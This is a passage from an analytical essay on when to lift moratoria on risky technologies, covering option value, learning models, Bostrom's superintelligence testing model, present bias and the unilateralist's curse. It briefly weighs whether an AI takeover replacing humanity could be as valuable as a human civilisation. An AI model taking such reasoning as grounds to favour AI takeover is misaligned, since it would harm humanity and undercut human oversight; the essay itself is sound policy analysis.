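Barnett allows that there could be a utilitarian case for delay. Someone might argue that AI systems won't be conscious, will cause great suffering, or will care less than humans do about well-being. But Barnett complains that advocates of delay rarely make these arguments or offer evidence for them.

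One critic replied that the burden of proof is on Barnett, because he also gives no evidence for his own strong claim that a civilisation of AIs would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, since an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than ours. Another critic said that AIs probably won't care about the things humans care about, so the future would be worse by human values. Barnett asked whose values these were, given how much people disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to hear how the argument sounds.

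Barnett's argument requires the average value of an AI civilisation to match that of a human one almost exactly. Suppose an AI civilisation would on average be worth 99.99% as much. Preventing the takeover would then save only a ten-thousandth of the future's value, but by the 2003 reasoning, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a thousand years of delay. Someone who is merely unsure about the value of AI lives is unlikely to find that the two averages match to four decimal places. Barnett's argument does expose a weakness in this reasoning, because if the average were slightly above 100%, the same arithmetic would count a takeover as an improvement. Most people who favour delay would reject that result, which suggests that he is right about their reasons.

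Some of them say so, including the first critic, who valued human civilisation above one that had killed everybody to replace it. This position isn't strictly utilitarian, but it is common, and a committee deciding when to end a moratorium doesn't have to be strictly utilitarian.

### The long reflection

If delay loses as little value as *Astronomical Waste* implies, people could also use it to work out which kind of future is best. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call such a period the "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places it after humanity has reduced existential risk to a low level and before humanity takes irreversible, large-scale steps such as settling other galaxies or redesigning human nature. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue during this period, which Ord compares to the Renaissance.

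Ord guesses that centuries or more would be worthwhile. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years. That is 0.001% of a billion-year future, so by the arithmetic above, the reflection would be worth the delay if it made that future 0.001% better on average. A purely person-affecting view leads to a very different conclusion, because unless medicine had already stopped ageing, everyone alive at the start would die long before the end, whether the reflection lasted 300 years or 10,000.

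Ord proposes a condition for ending the reflection instead of a date. People wouldn't have to finish the discussion, but before each irreversible step they should be confident enough about the broad shape of their goal. Reflection could then end in stages, starting with the safest decisions. This condition doesn't settle how much confidence is enough or who decides, so a critic who rejects every end date could now object that another century of thought would make humanity a little wiser.

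MacAskill has since become more guarded. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he treats a full long reflection as an ideal the world is unlikely to reach, and recommends approximations to it, such as keeping options open and letting societies experiment. He also points out the paradox that, to stop anyone from fixing the world's values too early, people would have to fix some institutions in place, including those that protect the debate.

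The economist Robin Hanson thinks those institutions are the main danger. In a 2021 essay, he objected that a long reflection would need something like a world government, strong enough to stop any group from going ahead on its own. Such a government would be well placed to make the pause permanent. The people living under it would have grown up with the restrictions, and anyone who wanted to leave for another star would need its permission.

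## Waiting for evidence instead of a date

A committee with a narrower question than Toby Ord's long reflection can also wait for evidence instead of a date. Suppose next year's experiments might show that the laboratory method is harmless, or that it is deadly. Rather than fix a date before seeing the results, the committee does better to choose a rule that sets out which results would end the moratorium, which would turn it into a ban, and what to do if no results arrive. Waiting for evidence would not help the people in Bostrom's basic model, because they know from the start how fast the risk will fall.

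### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974 explain why the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that a developer wants to build on. Nobody knows yet how much people will value the land in its natural state. The developer can leave it alone this year and still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Building now therefore gives up the chance to act on what people learn later, and a small expected profit may not make up for that.

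Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners take irreversible steps too often when they replace each uncertain quantity with its average and treat that average as certain, even if they don't mind risk. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open when later information may improve it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, and next year the firm will learn whether it is worth 150 or 70, with equal chances. A firm that builds now gains 10 on average. A firm that waits will build only in the good case, so it gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Although building today is profitable on average, the firm should wait unless the delay costs it more than 15.

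The firm gains this 15 by waiting only because it will learn the factory's value in a year and can still decide not to build.

### A test that takes a year

Suppose the laboratory method is either safe or dangerous, and nobody can change which. (Safety work, which lowered the risk in the earlier examples, plays no part here.) Resuming gains 20 if the method is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20%. Keeping the laboratory staffed but idle costs 2 a year until the committee either resumes or gives the method up for good. Researchers can finish a perfect test in a year. The committee could choose any of these plans:

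- Resume now: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4.
- Never resume: 0.
- Resume in a year, whatever the test shows: −4 − 2 = −6.
- Wait a year and resume only if the method passes: 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14.

If the method is safe, the last two plans end the moratorium on the same day. They differ by 20 because the committee with the rule avoids a 20% chance of losing 100. No fixed date could achieve this, since the committee would have to choose it without knowing whether the method was safe.

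In the example, there is also a limit to how long the committee should wait. The test is worth 16 before subtracting the losses from waiting, and eight idle years would cancel out that value. If the test were nine years away, the committee should give up the method now.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a dangerous method fails the test 90% of the time and a safe one passes 90% of the time. The chance that the method is safe and passes is then 72%, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 2%. Waiting for this test is worth 0.72 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 − 2 = 10.4. The chance of danger is 2.7% after a pass and 69% after a failure. Resuming is worthwhile whenever that chance is below one in six, so the committee should resume after a pass.

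If the test were right only 60% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of danger to 14%. That is low enough to resume, but the test would not be worth a year's wait, so the committee should give up the method at once. If the test were right only 55% of the time, a pass would still leave the chance of danger at 17%. The committee would refuse to resume whatever the result, so it would have no reason to run the test.

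Now suppose researchers can repeat the 90% test every year, and that a mistake one year doesn't make a mistake the next year more likely. The best rule is to resume as soon as passes outnumber failures, and to give up as soon as failures lead by two. This rule sets no end date, but the moratorium lasts about 1.4 years on average. There is a 9% chance that it lasts more than two years and less than a 1% chance that it lasts more than four.

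After a first pass, the committee should resume research rather than spend another year on a second test. A second pass would lower the chance of danger from 2.7% to 0.3%, but resuming after the first pass is worth 16.8, while running the second test is worth 16.6.

### When the moratorium stops the test

Suppose the test requires the experiments that the moratorium forbids. The chance of danger then stays at 20% every January. Resuming has an expected value of −4 each time the committee meets, so the committee extends the moratorium. After ten years it has lost 20 and learned nothing about the danger. The critic who asks for another year never has to say anything false, because resuming is a bad bet every time. But the committee has no reason to expect the moratorium to end, and it would have avoided that loss by giving up the method in the first year.

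If the chance of danger had been 10%, resuming at once would have been worth 8, and the committee should never have stopped the work. So a temporary halt is never the best choice if people neither learn anything nor make the method safer during it. They should carry on if the chance of danger is below one in six and impose a ban if it is higher.

The committee could exempt the experiment from the moratorium. Suppose that if the method is dangerous, the experiment has a 10% chance of causing the disaster. That adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, so waiting for the result is still worth 12. For a disaster a hundred times worse, the same experiment would carry an expected loss of 200, and the committee should forbid it unless that chance was below 0.7%. A harmless test would still be worth 14 however bad the disaster, so finding a safe substitute for the experiment matters more as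 the possible disaster gets worse.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a test is possible. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that if it is, researchers have a 50% chance of completing it in any given year. Their chance of success in the first year is then 25%. That chance is worth 4, and waiting a year loses 2, so the committee should wait. If the researchers fail, the chance that a test is possible drops to one in three, and a second year is worth 2.7. If they fail again, it drops to one in five, and a third year is worth only 1.6, less than the 2 lost by waiting.

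The committee should therefore stop waiting after two years without a test. If the chance of danger is 10%, it should wait one year and then resume without the test. A committee that waits for evidence still needs a deadline, and it should decide in advance whether the moratorium then lapses or becomes a ban.

### Whether people can learn without building

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. An early moratorium keeps the technology easy to change but may delay finding out what harm it does. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could correct cheaply once they discovered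 a mistake, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma.

The dilemma is more serious if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology. Economists who model AI regulation have started from opposite assumptions about whether this is true, which explains much of their disagreement about timing.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence comes with time, however few people use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows more productive every year. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster. If so, the disaster has a 5% chance of striking each year, and half the sectors using the technology at that point can't switch back. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that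 one is coming, to 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty.

The best plan in this model is to let sectors adopt the new technology in stages, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the model's formula, the first sector should wait about 18 years, and the chance of a disaster has fallen to roughly 3% by the time the last sector adopts the technology. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the first sector should start after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

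In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that such a technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also means people lose less by waiting, because their future output grows almost as fast as they discount it. The journal version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) limits this result to technologies whose possible damage is large.

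The long waits also depend on the example's assumption that the new technology is at first no more productive than the old one, so early adopters would take a risk for almost no gain. The assumption about learning matters more. Acemoglu and Lensman made it mostly for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That is plausible for a country that waits while others go ahead, but much less so for a worldwide moratorium on all use, during which a year without reported harm might mean only that nobody has used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may in practice speed up learning or add to the risk, and suggest that regulators might try a technology in a few sectors first.

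Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people learn about harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first period equals the share of possible uses they have adopted, so with no adoption they learn nothing.

Suppose the laboratory's payoffs of 20 and −100 came once in each period, and the committee could withdraw the method after a bad first one. Resuming has an expected value of −4 in the first period. But there is an 80% chance that the method proves safe and brings another 20, so the two periods together are worth 12. The committee should resume today, at a loss on average, to find out what it has. In general, if b is the benefit per period, d the damage that a harmful technology does before subtracting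 that benefit, and δ the weight people give to the second period, they should start at once if the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus.) Here b is 20 and d is 120. If the second period counts as much as the first, the limit is 29%, compared with 17% for a committee with nothing to learn.

A committee should be more cautious if nobody can reverse adoption. Without discounting, a committee that puts the chance of danger at 10% should allow 90% of possible uses in the first period, compared with all of them if there were nothing to learn. At 18%, it should allow about 46%, compared with none if there were nothing to learn. At 20%, the irreversible losses outweigh the value of learning, so it should keep the halt.

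Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning "lab learning" and compares the two kinds. This table shows how each changes how much people should use the technology in the first period, compared with when they can't learn. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology without further evidence.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Use it more | Optimists use it less, pessimists may use it more |
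| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists use it less, pessimists don't change |

Gans gives a reasonable account of where each kind of learning works. Laboratory tests are useful when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They are less useful when the harm depends on how millions of people react. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial and still change how people behave once everybody has it.

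The case for learning by use also depends on people surviving the harm they learn from. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to. If a disaster would kill everyone, the damage in the first period includes the loss of everything people would have had afterwards, and even a small chance of it may outweigh the benefits of starting now. His argument is therefore much stronger for ending a moratorium early on chatbots in schools than on research on a lethal virus.

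*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning in both ways and allows for harms that appear only after long, wide use. In the model, a regulator oversees a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to gamble. Nobody can scale the technology back down once it has grown. A regulator who wants to guard against the worst case does best by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and resetting the cap as evidence comes in.

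The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology. A firm that goes up to the cap leaves society no worse off than the regulator would have. If the firm stops short, it must have seen something worrying, and when a firm that likes taking risks holds back, society benefits too. If the technology can take only a limited number of sizes, no other policy both gives this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. The regulator still has to judge how likely harm is and what society would gain or lose at each scale. But it can let the technology grow a little to see what happens, instead of having to choose between a complete halt and a complete release.

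### Bostrom's testing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds tests to his multiphase model. An AI system has been built but not launched, and nobody knows how dangerous it is. Its probability of causing a catastrophe starts at one of seven levels (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%), which people consider equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time this work removes another 20% of the remaining risk, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

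By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%, so the system has a 40% chance of failing the test. If it passes, people should lower their estimate of the risk to 24%. If it fails, they should raise it to 64%, although the safety work has made the system no worse. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the end of the period he models. At each step, people compare launching now with waiting, given all the results so far.

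The table shows the average wait under this policy, in years after the system exists. Before then, risk falls by 5% a year. People don't know the true starting risk, so they can only respond to the test results. The last column gives the best fixed pause for people who start with the same uncertainty and have no tests.

| Years until the system exists | True risk 5% | True risk 20% | True risk 50% | True risk 80% | Average over all seven levels | Best fixed pause |
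|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

(Bostrom describes the seven levels as the risk when the system first exists, but the results in the lower rows fit only if they are the risk today.)

If the system exists today, people without tests should pause for 3.9 years, whatever its true risk. With tests, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Testing lengthens the average wait by over a year and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

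Tests can also bring the launch forward. In another scenario, the system exists today and safety work in the middle years goes twice as fast, removing 10% of the risk a year. The best fixed pause is 6.3 years, but with tests the average wait is 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off because they don't spend years waiting once the system has passed its tests. Tests lengthen the average wait in four of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and shorten it in the other four.

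Tests improve the expected outcome by at most 3.6%, and in one scenario by less than 0.1%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and not very sensitive. If the system exists today and progress in the middle years is 5% a year, the tests come after about two months, seven months, 1.7 years, six years and almost 17 years. They become rarer because each one has to wait for more safety work, and that work slows down. So people whose system keeps failing, who need the evidence most, wait longest for the next result. Bostrom adds that real tests might also show researchers what to work on next, which his model leaves out.

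Bostrom thinks a law that allowed a launch once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright moratorium, but that it could be hard to specify sensible criteria precisely enough. In his model, people know exactly how often a system at each level of risk will fail a safety test, so they know how much to trust a pass. Without that knowledge, two people could see the same pass and disagree about whether to estimate the risk at 24% or 39%.

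He also says the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the one-year test example, waiting is worth 14 to a committee that would resume after a pass and give up after a failure. It is worth −6 to a committee that would resume even after a failure. A committee that would extend the moratorium even after a pass gets −2 for the first year and loses another 2 each time it asks for more evidence.

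## Why an agreed end date keeps being postponed

A committee may ask for more time even when it has learned nothing new. Suppose it worked out long ago that year 14 would be the best time to lift its moratorium, and every estimate behind that date has proved correct. The members may still postpone because they are avoiding an unpleasant task, because their standard for stopping is too vague to apply, or because they expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay. They may also be different people from those who chose the date. A remedy for one of these causes may not work for another.

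### Putting off an unpleasant task

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which an event loses the same percentage of its value for each year it is delayed. People who discount this way are consistent over time, because they never switch their preference between two options just because both are closer.

O'Donoghue and Rabin argue in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that in February, almost anyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most people would put the work off until 15 April. This is called time inconsistency, because they reject their own plan without having learned anything new. The habit behind it is called present bias.

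Hyperbolic discounting produces present bias because the value of an event falls steeply over the first stretch of waiting and gently after that. In one common version, an event t years away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t). Moving it from today to next year halves its value, but moving it from ten years away to eleven takes off only 8%. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a simpler version, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If u₀ is how well things go now and u₁, u₂ and so on are how well they go in later years, people try to maximise

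u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ is ordinary yearly discounting, and β, a number below 1, is an extra penalty on everything that isn't happening now.

Suppose lifting the moratorium places a burden of 10 on the committee in the year it acts, through hearings, drafting and stress, and each year of delay adds a burden of 3. Let β be one half and ignore ordinary discounting. While the date is still years away, the members halve all the burdens, so lifting on time counts as 5 and lifting a year late as 6.5, and they plan to lift it on time. When the date arrives, lifting counts as the full 10, while waiting a year still counts as 6.5, so they postpone. They face the same comparison every year after that. Five postponements add a burden of 15, and the original 10 still remains.

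The members wait because they expect to act next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such people naive. Sophisticated people know that they will be just as tempted next time, so they consider how long the wait will really be. Acting now counts as 10, a three-year wait as 9.5 and a four-year wait as 11, so a sophisticated committee would never knowingly accept more than three years. For naive people, even a slight bias toward the present can be ruinous. If a year's delay added only 0.5 and the members gave the future 95% of its proper weight, waiting a year would count as 9.975. That is still less than 10, so they would postpone every year.

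Present bias can also end a moratorium too early, if the people deciding get the rewards first and face the harm later. Suppose lifting the moratorium in the first year brings an immediate gain of 10, and the gain rises by 3 with each year of waiting, to 22 in the fifth. With β at one half, a naive committee waits in the first year because it expects to hold out for the 22, but it gives in the next year and takes the 13. A sophisticated committee foresees that it would give in, so it takes the 10 immediately. A company with a product ready to sell is more likely to be in this position than a regulator.

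In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that hyperbolic discounting could in theory extend a pause on AI forever, because the decision-makers would put off the launch each time the agreed date arrived. He compares them to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Exponential discounting could explain the swimmer's hesitation only at a rate of about 50% a minute, which would reduce a pleasure an hour away to less than a billionth of a billionth of its value.

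Prudent people also say "not today", so saying it doesn't show that someone is biased. If lifting the moratorium would be much safer next year, the members should have accounted for that when they chose the date. A better test is to ask them which year they would choose to end a new moratorium with the same numbers. If they still say year 14, their reluctance comes from the date being close.

### The self-torturer

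In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems to bring him $10,000 and no extra pain. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back.

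A committee that extends its moratorium a week at a time may gain a little safety with each extension, because another test result might come in. Hardly anyone notices the harm from a single week's delay, but the harm adds up over many extensions. A promise to lift the moratorium once the work is "safe enough" doesn't help much, because nobody can identify the week in which it becomes so.

*Dynamic Choice* (2007), Chrisoula Andreou's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the man's preferences as a loop. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. In 2006 Andreou argued that a community could have the same problem. It values its health, but it also values luxuries whose production causes cancer. Another month of production does no significant harm, but many years of it do a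 great deal. The community could ruin itself without the conflicts of interest that people usually blame for environmental damage. A committee could likewise vote unanimously for every extension of a moratorium and still regret how long it lasted.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer to somebody writing a book. No single hour at the desk is necessary, so at four o'clock on a Sunday the writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. But a writer who reasoned like this every time would never finish. The pattern is irrational even though no single choice in it is. They conclude that the writer is *permitted* to go back to work at four, even if reading the article would be more enjoyable and would do the book no harm.

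This gives the committee an answer to the critic who asks for another year. The committee doesn't have to prove that this year is the best one, because it has to end the moratorium at some point and this year is within the reasonable range. However, the answer doesn't identify any year in which another extension would be wrong.

Critics doubt that the puzzle needs a new theory. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a philosophy blog post, argues that such aims are matters of degree and have no vague finishing line. A writer, for example, doesn't aim for a book that is just good enough, because a better one would always be preferable. If safety is also a matter of degree, the committee should ask whether another year's improvement is worth the delay, rather than whether the work is safe enough. Luke Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* compares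 the reasoning to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

The critics are right about the laboratory, because people can count the harm from delay. A week's delay leads to about 19 deaths, while a week of safety work in the fifteenth year of waiting prevents about 18. The extension is therefore a mistake, even though nobody would notice the difference in any one week. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a similar reply to Quinn by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. If the man describes his pain many times at each setting, he might call it moderate 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next, which is evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may care only about how he feels at the moment.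 That answer has little force when the harm is other people's deaths.

A committee that has waited too long is also better off than the man at setting 900. He is stuck with the pain, but the committee can stop the harm from delay at any time, and its past delay is no reason to wait longer.

The same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, that every date is too late, because lifting the moratorium one day earlier would save nearly three lives and make no noticeable difference to safety. So this reasoning can't help the committee choose a date.

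### When the members change

Bostrom's footnote also describes how a launch could keep being postponed without anyone being inconsistent. The people with influence over it might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have reason to wait a few decades. By the time those decades have passed, new people have replaced them, with their own reasons for delay.

Replacing the people who agreed on an end date is not enough by itself to postpone it. In Bostrom's basic model, people with the same death rate launch the technology at the same level of risk, so newcomers with the same death rate as their predecessors would keep the date. But they might move it if the best date for each person depended on age.

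Suppose a committee decides when to lift a moratorium, and lifting it would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, which no amount of work could reduce, but would otherwise add 30 years to every life. A member aged 45 who is sure to live to 80 without it can expect 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 more years if the committee lifts the moratorium now. If it waits until she is 79, she can expect 34 + 0.9 × 31 = 61.9, so she votes to lift it in 34 years. But members retire at 65, and the 45-year-olds who replace them do the same calculation and vote to wait another 34 years. The moratorium therefore never ends, even though every member wants it to end in a definite year and never changes her mind. People of 79 outside the committee would gain almost 27 years on average if it ended today.

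Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets each step and doesn't expect another. He seems perfectly rational at every step, although he ends in agony. New committee members are like him if they treat their extension as the first and last, but they can read about earlier extensions in the minutes. If their predecessors granted three extensions for the same reason and they grant a fourth, they should expect their successors to grant a fifth.

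Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because if one developer kept waiting, another would go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. In my example, giving older people some of the votes would help.

### Blame for disasters and for delays

If a disaster follows the lifting of a moratorium, everyone knows which official signed the order, but the people who die because a moratorium went on too long mostly can't be identified. Their families may never learn that the technology would have saved them.

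Suppose the official in charge of the laboratory moratorium counts a death from delay as a tenth of a death from disaster, because that is roughly how newspapers will treat it. She would then think it worth waiting another year for a fall in risk of as little as 0.05 percentage points, instead of 0.5. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, she should want to wait 36 years instead of 14, which would raise expected deaths from about 23,150 to about 36,900. She could sincerely agree that ending the moratorium in year 14 is best for the public and still find a reason to extend it when that year comes.

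Drug approval is the standard example. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962. Her caution was right, but a reviewer who delayed a good drug for just as long would probably have gone unnoticed. This imbalance in blame can disappear when the people harmed by a delay know who they are. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. These episodes show that blame can encourage or discourage delay, but two cases aren't enough to establish how strong its effect usually is.

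Bostrom thinks a government halt is more likely to last too long if it grew out of a mass campaign that stigmatised the technology than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. An official who lifted a halt that began with such a campaign would face public anger even if no disaster followed.

Fear of blame is a weaker explanation for delaying the launch of a superintelligence when the feared disaster is human extinction, because nobody would be left to assign blame. An official might still fear a smaller accident or protests on launch day.

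### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen's remedy is resolute choice, in which people who have adopted a good plan should carry it out even if they would prefer something else when the time comes. In the example of present bias, a resolute committee lifts the moratorium on the agreed day and accepts the loss of 10, although the loss from waiting seems to be only 6.5. McClennen and David Gauthier argue that rationality means following the method of deciding that serves people best overall, and a committee that keeps its plans does better than one that reconsiders them every year.

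The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to explain why many philosophers hesitate to accept this. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. You would get the money before the time came to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. McClennen and Gauthier say that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink. To many people, that looks like a day of illness for nothing. A government would face a similar choice if it persuaded laboratories to stop work by promising to let them resume in ten years. After ten years it would already have had their cooperation, and it might prefer to extend the pause.

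Resolute choice also offers little guidance for a moratorium that began without an end date. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) objects that a self-torturer who never made a plan and goes all the way to setting 1,000 breaks no rule about keeping plans, yet has plainly gone wrong. White proposes that people should be guided by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not they adopted them. A committee with no end date could therefore ask which date it should have set. If that date has passed, the committee needs a good reason to continue the moratorium.

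Small departures from a plan may be harmless. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is irrational about planning to stop at setting 25 and stopping at 26 instead. At the laboratory, lifting the moratorium in year 15 instead of year 14 leads to about 85 extra deaths on average, which is bad but far from ruinous. The greater danger is that the committee will postpone again in year 15 for the same reason.

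### Binding dates and charges for delay

A law that ends the moratorium on a fixed date doesn't rely on anyone's resolve. It also makes the official less likely to be blamed, since she can say the law set the date. But it imposes the first committee's preferences on later members, who may have equally good reasons for their own. And it does great harm if the risk rises just before the date.

The table gives the expected deaths from year 14 onward in two cases: the laboratory's risk has fallen to 4.6% as planned, or a new discovery has just sent it back to 20%.

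| What the committee does in year 14 | If nothing has changed | If the risk is back at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the moratorium whatever has happened | 9,150 | 40,000 |
| Postpones for 5 years whatever has happened | 10,400 | 28,600 |
| Postpones for 26 years whatever has happened | 26,600 | 28,600 |
| Waits 14 more years only if the risk has jumped | 9,150 | 23,150 |

If the committee would otherwise keep postponing for 26 years, a binding date is better unless the chance of a jump is above about 60%. If it would postpone for only five years, a binding date is worse once that chance passes about 10%. A binding date therefore makes sense when the committee is likely to postpone for a very long time or the technology is unlikely to produce surprises.

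The committee could instead penalise postponement without forbidding it, much as people who struggle to save for retirement sometimes join schemes that penalise early withdrawals. Suppose each extension carried a penalty of 4, which the members felt on the day they voted for it. In the example of present bias, postponing would then count as 10.5 and lifting the moratorium as 10, so they would lift it. Now suppose an accident raises the burden of lifting to 20 this year, but it will return to 10 next year. The members would still accept the penalty and wait, as they should. With a penalty of 14, they would lift the moratorium despite the accident. The penalty must also fall on the members themselves, perhaps by making them defend each extension in public, because a fine paid from the public budget would hardly trouble them.

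### Requiring a new reason

The last row of the table is the best in both columns. To get that result, the committee needs a rule that it can extend the moratorium only for a reason it didn't know about when it set the end date. Quinn similarly held that people are still bound by a reasonable plan if they correctly anticipated all the facts when they made it, including how they would feel later.

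Under this rule, the critic's usual argument that a fifteenth year would make the work safer is not a new reason to postpone, because the committee already knew this when it chose year 14.

People who want an extension can nearly always find a new reason for one. If someone offers a spurious reason every year and the committee accepts half of them, the moratorium will run a year over on average. If the committee accepts nine in ten, the average overrun will be nine years. A stricter committee will reject more bad reasons but also some good ones. For the laboratory, rejecting a real jump in risk would lead to 16,850 extra deaths on average. The rule should also let the committee lift the moratorium early, for example if a discovery in year 5 made the method safe.

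Even real bad news isn't always a reason to wait. Suppose safety work has gone badly and the risk in year 14 is 10% instead of 4.6%. The committee will be tempted to extend the moratorium because the risk is more than twice what it expected. But if the risk took fourteen years to fall from 20% to 10%, safety work has removed less than 5% of the remaining risk each year. At that pace, waiting another year would prevent about 970 deaths and lead to 1,000. The committee should wait only if it has reason to expect faster progress.

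## When several parties can end or extend a moratorium

The dates in the previous sections apply when one committee decides for everyone. Suppose instead that five laboratories use the suspended method, and each estimates the best year to resume, which is in fact year 14. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If any laboratory may resume when it likes, the earliest estimate sets the date, which is on average three and a half years too early. If all five must agree, the moratorium lasts until the latest estimate, which is on average three and a half years too late.

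### The most optimistic party sets the date

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when each of several parties can act alone and all want what is best for everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the planet cools by almost a degree.

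Suppose it would be a mistake to resume the laboratory method now, and each of the five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one resumes too early is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is 88%. To keep the overall risk for five laboratories at 10%, each could have only a 2.1% chance of being wrong.

A moratorium can end too early even if no party is selfish and the parties are not optimistic on average. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the party that breaks a moratorium is the one most likely to have underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues mention a case in which one person's misjudgment was enough, though many others could have done the same thing. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two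 rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

### When everyone must agree

Now suppose that resuming would be right, that all five laboratories must consent, and that each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that nobody objects is 0.8^5, or 33%, so at least one laboratory blocks a justified resumption 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse, except that one party can block an action rather than take it. They compare it to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused.

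A wrong veto is easier to correct than a wrong resumption. If the laboratories formed new, independent judgements every January, vetoes would delay a justified end to the moratorium by about two years on average. If any laboratory could resume alone, repeating the decision would raise the chance of a premature restart from 41% in the first year to 79% over three years, assuming the method stayed dangerous.

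Few people reconsider the question from scratch each year, though. A laboratory that objects on principle will object again the next year, so its veto could last for as long as the laboratory exists.

### How many votes to require

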